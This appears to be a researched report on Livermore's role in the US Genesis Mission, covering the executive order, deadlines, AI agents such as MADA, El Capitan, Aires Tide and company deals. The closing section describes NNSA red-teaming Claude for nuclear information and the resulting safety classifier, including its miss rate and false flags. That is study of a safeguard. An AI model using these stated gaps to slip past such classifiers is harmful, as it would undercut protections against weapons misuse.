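# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Role in the Genesis Mission

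## The executive order and the official plans

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that uses artificial intelligence to speed up research in science, energy and national security. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns 17 national laboratories. The department is to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, data and experimental equipment to AI models in one shared system, the American Science and Security Platform. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the 17, supplies the mission's technical director, runs the supercomputer El Capitan and leads ten of the first research projects.

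Livermore designs nuclear weapons. It opened in 1952 and works mainly for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that maintains the country's warheads. A contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs the site and a federal field office oversees it, according to a fact sheet from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025). Because the United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, much of the weapons work is now stockpile stewardship, in which scientists use simulations and laboratory experiments to judge whether ageing warheads are still safe and reliable. The laboratory also works on nuclear proliferation, terrorism and energy.

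Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, says the laboratory works almost entirely for NNSA and puts the weapons share of the fiscal 2027 budget request at 89%. That percentage is the group's figure, not DOE's. NNSA also funds work against proliferation, so not all of the laboratory's work for NNSA is weapons work.

### What the order requires

Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is five pages long. It assigns duties to officials and names no individual laboratory. The secretary of energy carries out the mission within the Department of Energy (DOE) and may delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee. The president's assistant for science and technology provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. On the day of the order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright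 picked Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, to run daily operations, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Gil still held that role a year later.

Section 3 lists what the secretary must put on the platform:

- computing power, from the laboratories' supercomputers and from secure cloud services;
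- AI frameworks, including agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out a task in several steps;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models (large models that researchers train on broad data and then adapt) for particular sciences;
- secure access to government, company and open datasets;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The research challenges must span priority domains that include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Nuclear weapons are not on that list, but in a press release the same day DOE promised AI systems for "the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile". The weapons work was more explicit eight months later in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*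 (2026), which included a challenge in which NNSA and the Department of War pair simulation with AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. NNSA also took on a challenge to qualify new materials for the weapons complex, and another to trace nuclear material or bomb debris to its source. All of this is close to Livermore's existing work, though the release does not assign any of it to Livermore.

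Section 3(b) requires the secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. Under section 5(c), before companies and universities use the platform, the secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, settle who owns inventions (including those from AI-directed experiments), and impose strict rules on data access and export control. The secretary must also set up procedures to vet users to "the highest standards". Neither section sets a deadline. Both cover who and what gets onto the platform, but the order has no matching provision on how the platform's AI agents should behave once they are running.

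The order also provides no funding. It repeatedly makes implementation "subject to available appropriations", so the mission depends on Congress for money. Gil called the mission "limited by funding" in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a fiscal 2027 budget for the mission, and DOE was running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

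### Which deadlines DOE met

Counted from 24 November 2025, the order's main deadlines fall on these dates:

| Due date | What the secretary of energy had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify computing, storage and networking for the mission |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to bring in outside datasets securely |
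| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | Report to the president |

The order does not require the secretary to publish any of this, so outsiders can check only part of it. DOE was also fairly relaxed about the timetable. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reports that an official promised results "on an ongoing basis".

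DOE's list of challenges was on time or close to it. DOE had published 26 challenges by 13 February 2026, the date of the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The January deadline was for sending the list, so publication three weeks later is consistent with meeting it.

Security planning looks slower. Early in 2026 Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) that the teams were on track and had used AI from the first day both to attack and to defend their own systems. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides dated 27 March, described a department-wide group that was still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. The vetting rules were therefore unfinished four months into the mission.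 The 120-day deadline for a dataset plan had passed three days before the date on the slides, but that plan may be a separate document, so the slides do not prove that DOE missed the deadline.

The most important deadline is for initial operating capability, the first working version of the platform. DOE showed the platform to a full hall in Washington on 22 July, a month ahead of the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video and that some were disappointed. The video showed a gateway where researchers can pick an AI model, generate a key and start work without a separate purchase. Single sign-on lets staff of any partner institution log in with their own credentials. A manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee told FedScoop that setting this up took months of administrative and technical work.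 DOE said that 278 research teams would get access.

Most likely, DOE showed an early version of the platform in time but did not establish publicly that it had the capability Trump ordered. The order's requirement is hard to fail, since the secretary had only to "seek to demonstrate" the capability on at least one of the national challenges. FedScoop's report describes general access to tools but no result on a particular problem. DOE had promised a "minimum viable product" for 2026, which the mission's planning slides label separately from "initial operating capability". In September, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), DOE's web page for the programme, still presented the platform as under construction.

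The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. It goes to the president through two White House offices and must cover the platform's status, progress in linking the laboratories, who is using the system, partnerships, and research outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances". On the due date, the Department of Energy published a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), which reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions and an expanded list of 33 challenges. The fact sheet's release does not establish that the president received the required report. Its counts also measure activity rather than the scientific advances the report must cover.

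### Livermore's people and the five teams

In the official plans, Livermore staff help lead the mission. *A National Security AI Platform*, a February 2026 slide presentation by Peer-Timo Bremer, lists Brian Spears of Livermore as technical director and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois as his deputy. The technical leadership also includes two more Livermore staff, Jeff Hittinger as operations officer and Cameron Cornell as executive officer. Spears was still technical director at the July demonstration. The evidence for Hittinger and Cornell is the February list, and either could have been replaced since.

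Spears came to the job from Livermore's AI programme. He led the laboratory's AI strategy and the modelling behind the fusion ignition result at its National Ignition Facility, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD*. He also directed the AI Innovation Incubator, which builds research partnerships with companies, according to *Brian Spears*, a profile from MICDE, a computing institute at the University of Michigan. Bremer now directs that incubator and leads a group in Livermore's Center for Applied Scientific Computing. His slides are therefore an insider's account of a plan run by Spears, his predecessor at the incubator.

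Five teams, which Bremer calls pillars, divide the technical work. He calls the large problems that the platform should help solve "lighthouse" challenges.

| Team | Work | Leads in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hardware and software to train and run AI models | Sarp Oral (Oak Ridge), Siva Rajamanickam (Sandia) |
| Data | Prepares data from experiments and simulations for AI | Dana Grisham (Sandia), Ana Kupresanin (Lawrence Berkeley) |
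| Models | Builds agents and models that combine companies' AI with DOE expertise | Court Corley (Pacific Northwest), Earl Lawrence (Los Alamos) |
| Lighthouse challenges | Applies the platform to national problems | Kevin Dixon (Sandia), Don Haynes (Los Alamos), Shantenu Jha (Princeton Plasma Physics), Chris Ritter (Idaho) |
| Partnerships | Works with companies, universities and other agencies | Mike Lang (Los Alamos), Daniel Ratner (SLAC) |

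Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three NNSA weapons laboratories, each hold three of the 17 posts on Bremer's list. Livermore's are central posts, whose holders set direction and keep the organisation running, and no one from the laboratory leads a team. Los Alamos and Sandia both supply team leads, and every team has at least one lead from one of the two.

Funding is split in a similar way. In DOE's March slides, teams funded by the Office of Science build a shared computing service called the American Science Cloud and a consortium for AI models, while NNSA funds its own teams to work alongside them. The slides list the cloud's first infrastructure partners in detail, and none of the three weapons laboratories is among them. Livermore's share of the building work presumably belongs to the NNSA teams, which the slides show only as a single box marked "NNSA-Funded Teams".

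*Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy, commits the team to a system that works in open, restricted and classified settings and keeps models and data secure at each level. Most commercial AI services do not face this requirement. A platform without classified access would be of limited use to Livermore, whose most valuable data concern warheads.

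### How the closed loop works

The central idea in Bremer's design is a closed loop in which AI proposes a design, a simulation or experiment tests it, and the result guides the next proposal. He argues that companies have models that reason well, but scientific data to improve them is scarce. In his view, the laboratories can produce this data by running experiments, and better models would let the laboratories run experiments faster.

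Bremer describes the steps in general terms, but a fusion target can illustrate them. The target is a capsule of hydrogen fuel, about the size of a peppercorn, which the lasers at the National Ignition Facility compress until the fuel fuses. Suppose a physicist asks the platform for a capsule that releases more energy from the same laser pulse.

1. A knowledge agent collects what earlier experiments found. A hypothesis agent proposes a change, such as a thicker capsule wall.
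2. A design agent works backwards from the energy wanted to a set of possible shapes. Another agent sets up the physics simulation, which runs on a supercomputer, and an analysis agent ranks the results and estimates how uncertain each one is.
3. An experiment agent plans a test of the best candidate. The workshop makes the capsule, the lasers fire and the instruments record what happened.
4. Agents add the measurements to the shared data store, correct the models where the prediction was wrong, and plan the next round.

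Livermore has worked on parts of this for years. Spears was a principal architect of what the laboratory calls cognitive simulation, which improves predictions by using AI to combine simulations with precise experiments. The platform would add agents that carry the work from one step to the next instead of a scientist. Bremer envisions "hundreds of specialized agents", with planning agents above them that assemble teams and change the plan as conditions change. He does not say when a person must approve the next step. That omission may matter more when a loop orders work from a plant than when it runs only simulations.

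### The plan for 2026 to 2028

Bremer's timetable has one theme for each fiscal year, which in the US government starts on 1 October of the year before.

The focus for fiscal 2026 was automation. The teams were to deliver the minimum viable product, define the lighthouse problems, and put the platform's architecture through a security review. The early capabilities on his list include workflows with hundreds of agents, tasks that run for several days, and a "Genesis Data Lake" that agents can read from and write to on their own. The July video showed access to models and tools, which falls short of that list.

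The goal for fiscal 2027, which began two months ago, is "closed-loop autonomy". Workflows are meant to steer themselves over several days and repeat their loops many times, leading to progress on the lighthouse problems. Bremer expects the first measurable gains in pace and productivity at scale this fiscal year. The teams would also begin to use digital twins, which are running computer models of real facilities.

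In fiscal 2028, agents would "drive facilities", and what the facilities produce would be used to improve the AI. The goals for that year include doubling scientific and mission productivity, much sooner than under DOE's public aim, which allows ten years for American research and engineering to become twice as productive and have twice the impact. The executive order contains no such target. Officials also describe the target differently. Spears (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, writes of doubling the productivity of research and development, while the White House, in its July 2026 release, writes of doubling the country's "R&D output", which more spending alone could achieve. DOE's launch release gives neither a baseline nor a method of measurement, so there is not yet an agreed way to measure progress toward the target.

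The plan was still provisional when Bremer presented the slides, three months after the order and before any public demonstration of the platform. One of the goals for 2028, "Expansion of scale", still had the drafting note "better define this" beside it. The slides are good evidence of who holds which job and what those people intend to build, but they provide no evidence that a loop of this kind has yet run at Livermore or elsewhere in the mission.

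## El Capitan and the research projects

Livermore's main computer is El Capitan, which cost about $600 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it with AMD chips. It consists of 11,136 separate computers, called nodes, with four MI300A chips in each, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood in *El Capitan*. An MI300A combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work.

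El Capitan ranked second in the November 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, behind LineShine in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine had also ranked first in June, when TOP500 (2026) listed its measured speed as 2.198 exaflops and El Capitan's as 1.809 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). El Capitan has a slightly higher theoretical peak, at 2.821 exaflops against LineShine's 2.736, and draws about 30 megawatts.

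### Speed for simulation and speed for AI

The TOP500 list ranks computers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. The benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Weapons simulations generally need that accuracy because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A second benchmark, HPCG, requires the computer to spend more of its time fetching data from memory. El Capitan reaches only 17.41 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on HPCG, less than 1% of its peak. Many real simulations fall between these two benchmarks.

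AI models can work with much less precise arithmetic. Developers usually train them with 16-bit numbers, accurate to two or three digits, and sometimes with 8-bit ones. These take up at most a quarter of the memory of 64-bit numbers, and a chip can do many more operations on them at once. AMD rates the MI300A at about 980 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 16 times the 64-bit rate used to calculate El Capitan's peak in the ranking.

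A machine's rank can poorly reflect how useful it is for AI. LineShine, which has no graphics processors, came only fourth in June on a benchmark that uses lower-precision arithmetic for much of its calculation.

The following is this report's own estimate, not DOE's or Livermore's, of how long El Capitan would need to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. It assumes a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California law treats a model as a frontier model.

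1. At 16-bit precision, 44,544 chips at 980 trillion operations a second give a peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 operations a second, or 44 exaflops.
2. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the useful rate is about 1.75 × 10^19 operations a second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

At 20% utilisation, which is plausible for software not tuned for this machine, the run would take more than four months. Estimating from the Linpack speed instead would give a misleading figure of about 21 months. El Capitan could train a model of this size, but NNSA would have to give up the whole machine for months.

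### Where the mission's computing happens

That would be a large sacrifice, because El Capitan does classified work on the nuclear stockpile. Livermore also has a smaller, unclassified machine of the same design, Tuolumne, with 1,152 nodes and a peak of 294 petaflops, about a tenth of El Capitan's. Researchers can publish work done on Tuolumne much more easily, so most of the public evidence about Livermore's AI agents comes from there.

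DOE is putting the mission's new AI computers at other laboratories. Under plans it announced in October 2025, Oak Ridge gets Lux and Discovery, both with AMD chips, and Argonne gets Equinox, with about 10,000 Nvidia graphics processors, and Solstice, with about 100,000. Livermore therefore contributes to the mission's computing with machines that NNSA had already bought for other purposes.

Two mission projects have publicly known links to those machines. One is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that several NNSA sites designed partly on El Capitan. The other is the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a system of AI agents that design things by simulation. MADA predates the mission, and in August 2025 *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) reported that researchers were running it on both El Capitan and Tuolumne.

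A third project, ICECap, uses machine learning on El Capitan to design fusion experiments. Its researchers began the work on earlier Livermore machines, before the mission existed, so it is better evidence of what the laboratory could already do than of what the mission has added.

### MADA

DOE lists MADA among the mission's agent frameworks, and a DOE website offers Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's set-up guide, *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026). The code is on GitHub, so outside researchers can build their own agents with it.

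A scientist describes the problem to MADA in ordinary language. A design agent then proposes a batch of designs, and a geometry agent builds the mesh, the grid of small cells on which the simulation runs. A third agent submits the jobs to the supercomputer and collects the results. The design agent ranks the results and proposes the next batch. In the tests below, the agents ran on OpenAI models with no extra training and acted through a limited set of tools, such as one that submits a job. MADA covers the simulation half of the closed loop in the mission's plans, but not the experiment.

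In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025) used MADA to design a fusion capsule. They first trained an emulator, a neural network that imitates the full physics code, on about 3,000 simulations. In each round, the agent used images of the emulator's predictions to choose 20 new sets of dimensions for the capsule's layers. By the ninth round, all the designs it chose were above the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel sustains its own burning. The ignition was only simulated, and the researchers did not test the capsule with a laser.

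A larger test followed in 2026. Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, gave MADA a problem that also matters for fusion. When a heavy fluid accelerates into a lighter one, the boundary between them becomes unstable and the two mix, which can spoil a capsule's implosion. MADA had to find conditions that kept mixing low. The researchers scored each design with

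Q = (1/A) ∫ 4α(1 − α) dA

where α is the share of heavy fluid at each point and A is the area of the simulation. Q is 0 if the fluids stay completely separate and 1 if they are evenly mixed everywhere.

Eight of the design's ten variables were continuous, such as density and pressure, and the other two were whole numbers that set the pattern of the initial ripples on the boundary. MADA began with 200 designs spread across the whole range. The best two had different ripple patterns, so MADA proposed refining each and trying each with the other's pattern.

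| Study | Simulations | Lowest Q |
|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 200 | 0.0244 |
| Best design, refined | 1,000 | 0.0202 |
| Best design with the runner-up's ripples | 120 | 0.0329 |
| Runner-up, refined | 420 | 0.0204 |
| Runner-up with the best design's ripples | 60 | 0.0179 |

The smallest study produced the best design, and 1,420 simulations of plain refinement did worse, which is decent evidence that the agent made a useful choice. But this was a single campaign, and the researchers did not test another method with the same number of simulations (1,800).

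MADA asked for approval before it launched each follow-up study. The researchers had earlier tried fully autonomous agents, but these wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. Their experience is some evidence for requiring human approval in the mission's closed loops, at least before steps that use a lot of resources.

Livermore is also developing agents for the routine work around simulations. One framework builds, deploys, troubleshoots and tunes supercomputer programs, and can test how a program's speed changes as it uses more nodes, according to the laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Experts still guide the agents and check their work.

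### The July and October awards

On 22 July 2026 DOE announced the first 278 research projects under the mission. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts the available funding at $293 million and reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. According to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), DOE had selected the projects for award negotiations, so the agreements were not yet final.

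Livermore leads ten Phase I projects and is a partner in 19 more. Phase I is a trial stage. A project ends after it unless DOE selects the team for Phase II, which would normally add three years. The local news site DanvilleSanRamon describes all ten, which fall into six fields:

| Field | Projects that Livermore leads |
|---|---|
| Particle physics and cosmology | Combining data from different particle detectors; digital twins of laser-plasma accelerators; faster analysis of data from the Rubin Observatory |
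| Fusion and lasers | 3D printing of precise fusion targets; agents for laser diagnostics across the LaserNetUS network of facilities |
| Materials and quantum technology | Predicting defects in materials for future computers; superconducting microsystems and quantum control |
| Computing | Predicting how a program will perform from its compiled code |
| Earth science | Modelling turbulence, clouds and the atmosphere at high resolution |
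| Biology | Designing proteins that bind metals |

None of the ten is described as nuclear weapons work, although that is the laboratory's main business.

Ron Soltz leads the particle detector project, which extends FM4NPP, an existing foundation model for nuclear and particle physics. Detectors around a collision record different things, such as energy or the paths of charged particles. A model that learns from several detectors at once could identify a particle that looks ambiguous in any one of them.

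Yongqin Jiao leads the protein project, BIND. A metal-binding protein holds a metal ion among a few of its atoms, and the type and arrangement of those atoms affect which metal it binds and how tightly. The team wants a model to learn these patterns, with help from known biophysics, and then propose new proteins that could serve as catalysts or separate valuable metals from a mixture. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026), which names both leaders, includes these two projects because Brookhaven is a partner in them.

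The fusion target project is most closely connected to the mission's closed loop, because making each new capsule could delay the cycle. The team will build AI-based data pipelines for 3D printing the targets to the required precision.

Livermore leads more projects than Oak Ridge or either of the other weapons laboratories:

| Laboratory | Projects led |
|---|---|
| Livermore | 10 |
| Oak Ridge | 9 |
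| Los Alamos | 7 |
| Sandia | 6 |

The other laboratories' figures come from their own announcements: Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026) and Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Including projects led by other institutions, Oak Ridge takes part in 41, Livermore in 29 and Sandia in 23. These counts are a weak measure of each laboratory's importance to the mission because small and large projects count equally.

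In October DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new total as 297, but the 18 new projects and the 278 from July add up to 296. The missing project is probably Prometheus, which is led by Idaho National Laboratory and which Penn State described in July as the first Phase II award.

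Livermore probably gained no project in October. Other institutions lead at least nine of the 12 Phase II projects, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, MIT and Lawrence Berkeley. On 24 October, Livermore still listed its totals on its page as ten and 19. However, it may not have updated the page, and it could be a partner in one of the new projects.

### Aires Tide

The mission's first finished hardware came from the weapons laboratories. Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target, Aerospace Testing International reports. Engineers used AI to design its internal shape and to place sensors and other components, then 3D-printed it. The prototype is 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall.

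Livermore was one of four sites on the project, with Sandia, Los Alamos and the Kansas City National Security Campus, a factory for weapon components. Livermore used AI to optimise the payload and supplied modelling and simulation. NNSA (2026) reported that the design work ran on El Capitan and on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, but did not give the share of each.

*How AI and 3D Printing Fast-Tracked the NNSA's Aires Tide Prototype* (Steiner, 2026) reports that the team designed, built and tested the vehicle in five months. Two test drops took place in May 2026, from 32,000 feet (about 9.8 kilometres) over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA called both successful and plans to use the data in later designs, but its announcement contained no measurements from the flights. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a balloon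 dropping a scaled-down version, so the full-size vehicle may not have flown. A drop from 32,000 feet can test the structure and instruments, but it cannot reproduce the heat of re-entry from space.

NNSA says the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It did not publish the cost or identify the vehicle it used for comparison. If "seven times faster" refers to the five months, the usual process would take about three years. Some of the savings could come from 3D printing or from building a prototype instead of a qualified vehicle, and NNSA's figures do not separate these from the effect of AI.

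NNSA also called Aires Tide the first tangible demonstration of the mission's platform. But the test flights took place two months before DOE showed the shared platform in Washington, and the only computing known to have been used ran on NNSA's own machines. Aires Tide is good evidence that the weapons laboratories can build something together quickly with AI, and weaker evidence that the platform helped them.

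### Comparisons with older methods

Finding out whether AI speeds up research requires comparing an AI workflow with an older method on the same problem. Menon and colleagues did this in one of their tests of MADA, and the result was mixed.

The test simulated a copper plate hitting a copper target at two kilometres a second. Ripples on the far side of the target can turn into a jet of metal, and four numbers define their shape. A neural network trained on 1,024 simulations could predict the jet in about 10 milliseconds, compared with 30 minutes for a full simulation. The researchers compared five MADA runs with 100 runs of L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that starts at one point and follows the slope towards a better answer.

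When the goal was to make the jet as small as possible, all five MADA runs found the best answer in under 40 tries, while many of the optimiser's runs got stuck on worse ones. MADA settled on a good answer but missed the best one when the goal was to make the jet as large as possible.

The first result is less impressive than it looks. The smallest jet comes from a surface with no ripples, which a physicist could guess and which may well be in a language model's training data. The optimiser was also a fairly weak baseline, because each of its runs searched from a single random starting point. ICECap would be a stronger baseline. The 2025 conference abstract *Inertial Confinement Fusion on El Capitan* explains that ICECap uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of all the results so far to choose the next simulation. It tuned 17 design parameters at once with a few hundred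 simulations, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Breaking the ICE*. No published test compares MADA with ICECap.

The claims about saving people's time have less evidence behind them. In another test by Menon and colleagues, MADA ran 40 simulations in two batches and finished in about 40 minutes. They write that an expert would typically need days for a comparable study, but they did not time one. They argue that there is no direct baseline because no existing system does everything MADA does, but they could still time a scientist using ordinary scripts on the same problem. Shachar and colleagues accept that a traditional optimiser would also have succeeded on the fusion capsule. They see the agents' advantages as flexibility and the ability to explain their choices.

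The Phase I projects may provide better evidence. According to Sandia National Laboratories, teams must rigorously evaluate whether their AI workflows speed up discovery or improve predictions. Livermore's ten teams will therefore have to do this, but they could meet the requirement without making a direct comparison or publishing a result.

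## Agreements with AI companies

Livermore did not build the language models behind MADA. It used OpenAI's, and the mission as a whole depends on companies for frontier models. Bremer sees this as an exchange of models for scientific data, and his slides name five contributions from industry:

- tokens for frontier models (a token is a short piece of text, and companies usually charge by the number a model reads and writes);
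- cloud credits, which pay for time on a company's computers;
- engineers' working time;
- custom solutions;
- hardware.

The companies also want hard problems and experts who can judge the answers. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event at nine laboratories where more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback for use in developing later systems. A company would find it hard to hire that many specialists to evaluate its models' work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also said when it announced its part in the mission that it would use what it learned to develop its tools.

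### The legal form of the deals

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It usually involves no payment and does not bind either party to deliver anything. In a purchase, the laboratory pays for a defined product and can enforce the contract if the supplier does not deliver it. A cooperative research and development agreement covers a joint project. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how but cannot pay the company, and the agreement specifies in advance who will own any inventions.

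The companies and agencies announced most of their deals without giving the legal form, so some of the entries below are inferences.

| Date | Deal | Form |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI model on the Venado supercomputer | Signed agreement of an unstated type |
| July 2025 | Claude for Livermore's staff | Probably a purchase, since the product is a commercial one |
| August 2025 | Nuclear classifier by Anthropic and NNSA | Joint development, which resembles cooperative research |
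| December 2025 | DOE and 24 organisations | Memorandums of understanding |
| June 2026 | NNSA cloud with Amazon Web Services | Probably a purchase |
| July 2026 | Support from partners in the Genesis Mission Consortium | Commitments of an unstated type |

### From Venado to the Genesis Mission

OpenAI's agreement came first, ten months before the mission. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado at Los Alamos, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. The planned uses ranged from basic physics to protecting the power grid. They also included nuclear security, which OpenAI described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons and materials. For that work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases"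 and advice from its researchers with security clearances, so it seems to have kept some say over how the weapons laboratories used its model. By December 2025, it reported that its models were running on Venado.

Anthropic's deal was with Livermore alone and reached many more of its staff. In July 2025 Anthropic extended Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to about 10,000 scientists and other employees. This followed a pilot and a series of events, including one in March that helped introduce Claude to about 3,200 of the staff. Anthropic listed uses in fusion, 3D printing, biology and programming, and in the Livermore centre that predicts how a release of radioactive or toxic material will spread. Staff could load hundreds of documents, or more than 100,000 lines of code, into a single query.

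As far as the public record shows, the Anthropic deal did not let staff give Claude classified warhead data. Anthropic wrote of teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* mentions only unclassified data. Livermore was to get a version of Claude that met FedRAMP High, the federal security standard for cloud services that handle the most sensitive unclassified information, once it was approved.

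DOE then announced the mission's own agreements, memorandums with 24 organisations, on 18 December 2025. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia, as well as AMD and HPE, the builders of El Capitan. Each signatory had either answered a DOE request for information or already had a related project with the department or its laboratories. DOE set one technical condition, that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not tie the laboratories to one type of hardware.

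The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called these "24 new research partnerships". The companies described their agreements more cautiously. OpenAI's memorandum sets up a way to share information and a path to later agreements for particular projects. Anthropic announced a "multi-year partnership" but wrote only that it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic called the next stage "potential future arrangements".

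Partners made firmer offers in July 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments. In slides five months earlier, Bremer had promised "billions of dollars". The consortium then had 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations, alongside the 17 laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. The total is far larger than the $293 million available for the first research projects, but the two are hard to compare because the commitments include computing credits and model access as well as direct funding. Companies may also value their services at list price, which is more than they cost to provide. DOE did not divide the total by company or by laboratory, so Livermore's share is unknown.

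The main new arrangement for classified work in 2026 was a cloud that Livermore's parent agency, NNSA, launched with Amazon Web Services in June (NNSA, 2026). The cloud is for secret information and Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. Livermore could eventually use commercial models on weapons data there, though each model would presumably need its own approval.

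### The nuclear classifier

NNSA has also worked with Anthropic on the risk that Claude could help someone build a bomb. The result is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes how the two sides made it:

1. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what nuclear information they could extract.
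2. NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from NNSA's examples. This way NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.
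4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

In preliminary testing, the classifier correctly labeled 96.2% of the prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labeled the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as harmless.

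If every error was a missed harmful prompt, then the 3.8% of prompts the classifier got wrong were 5.2% of the harmful ones, so harmful prompts made up about 73% of the test set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In ordinary use, only a tiny fraction of prompts are harmful, and false alarms matter much more. The test was too small to measure the false alarm rate well. With 400 prompts, for example, only about 110 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 3% of harmless nuclear conversations could still label all 110 correctly.

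When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a useful blind check, but the testers' prompts were deliberately concerning, and a real weapons programme would try to make its prompts look innocent.

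Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier matters. The institute, summarizing her view, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

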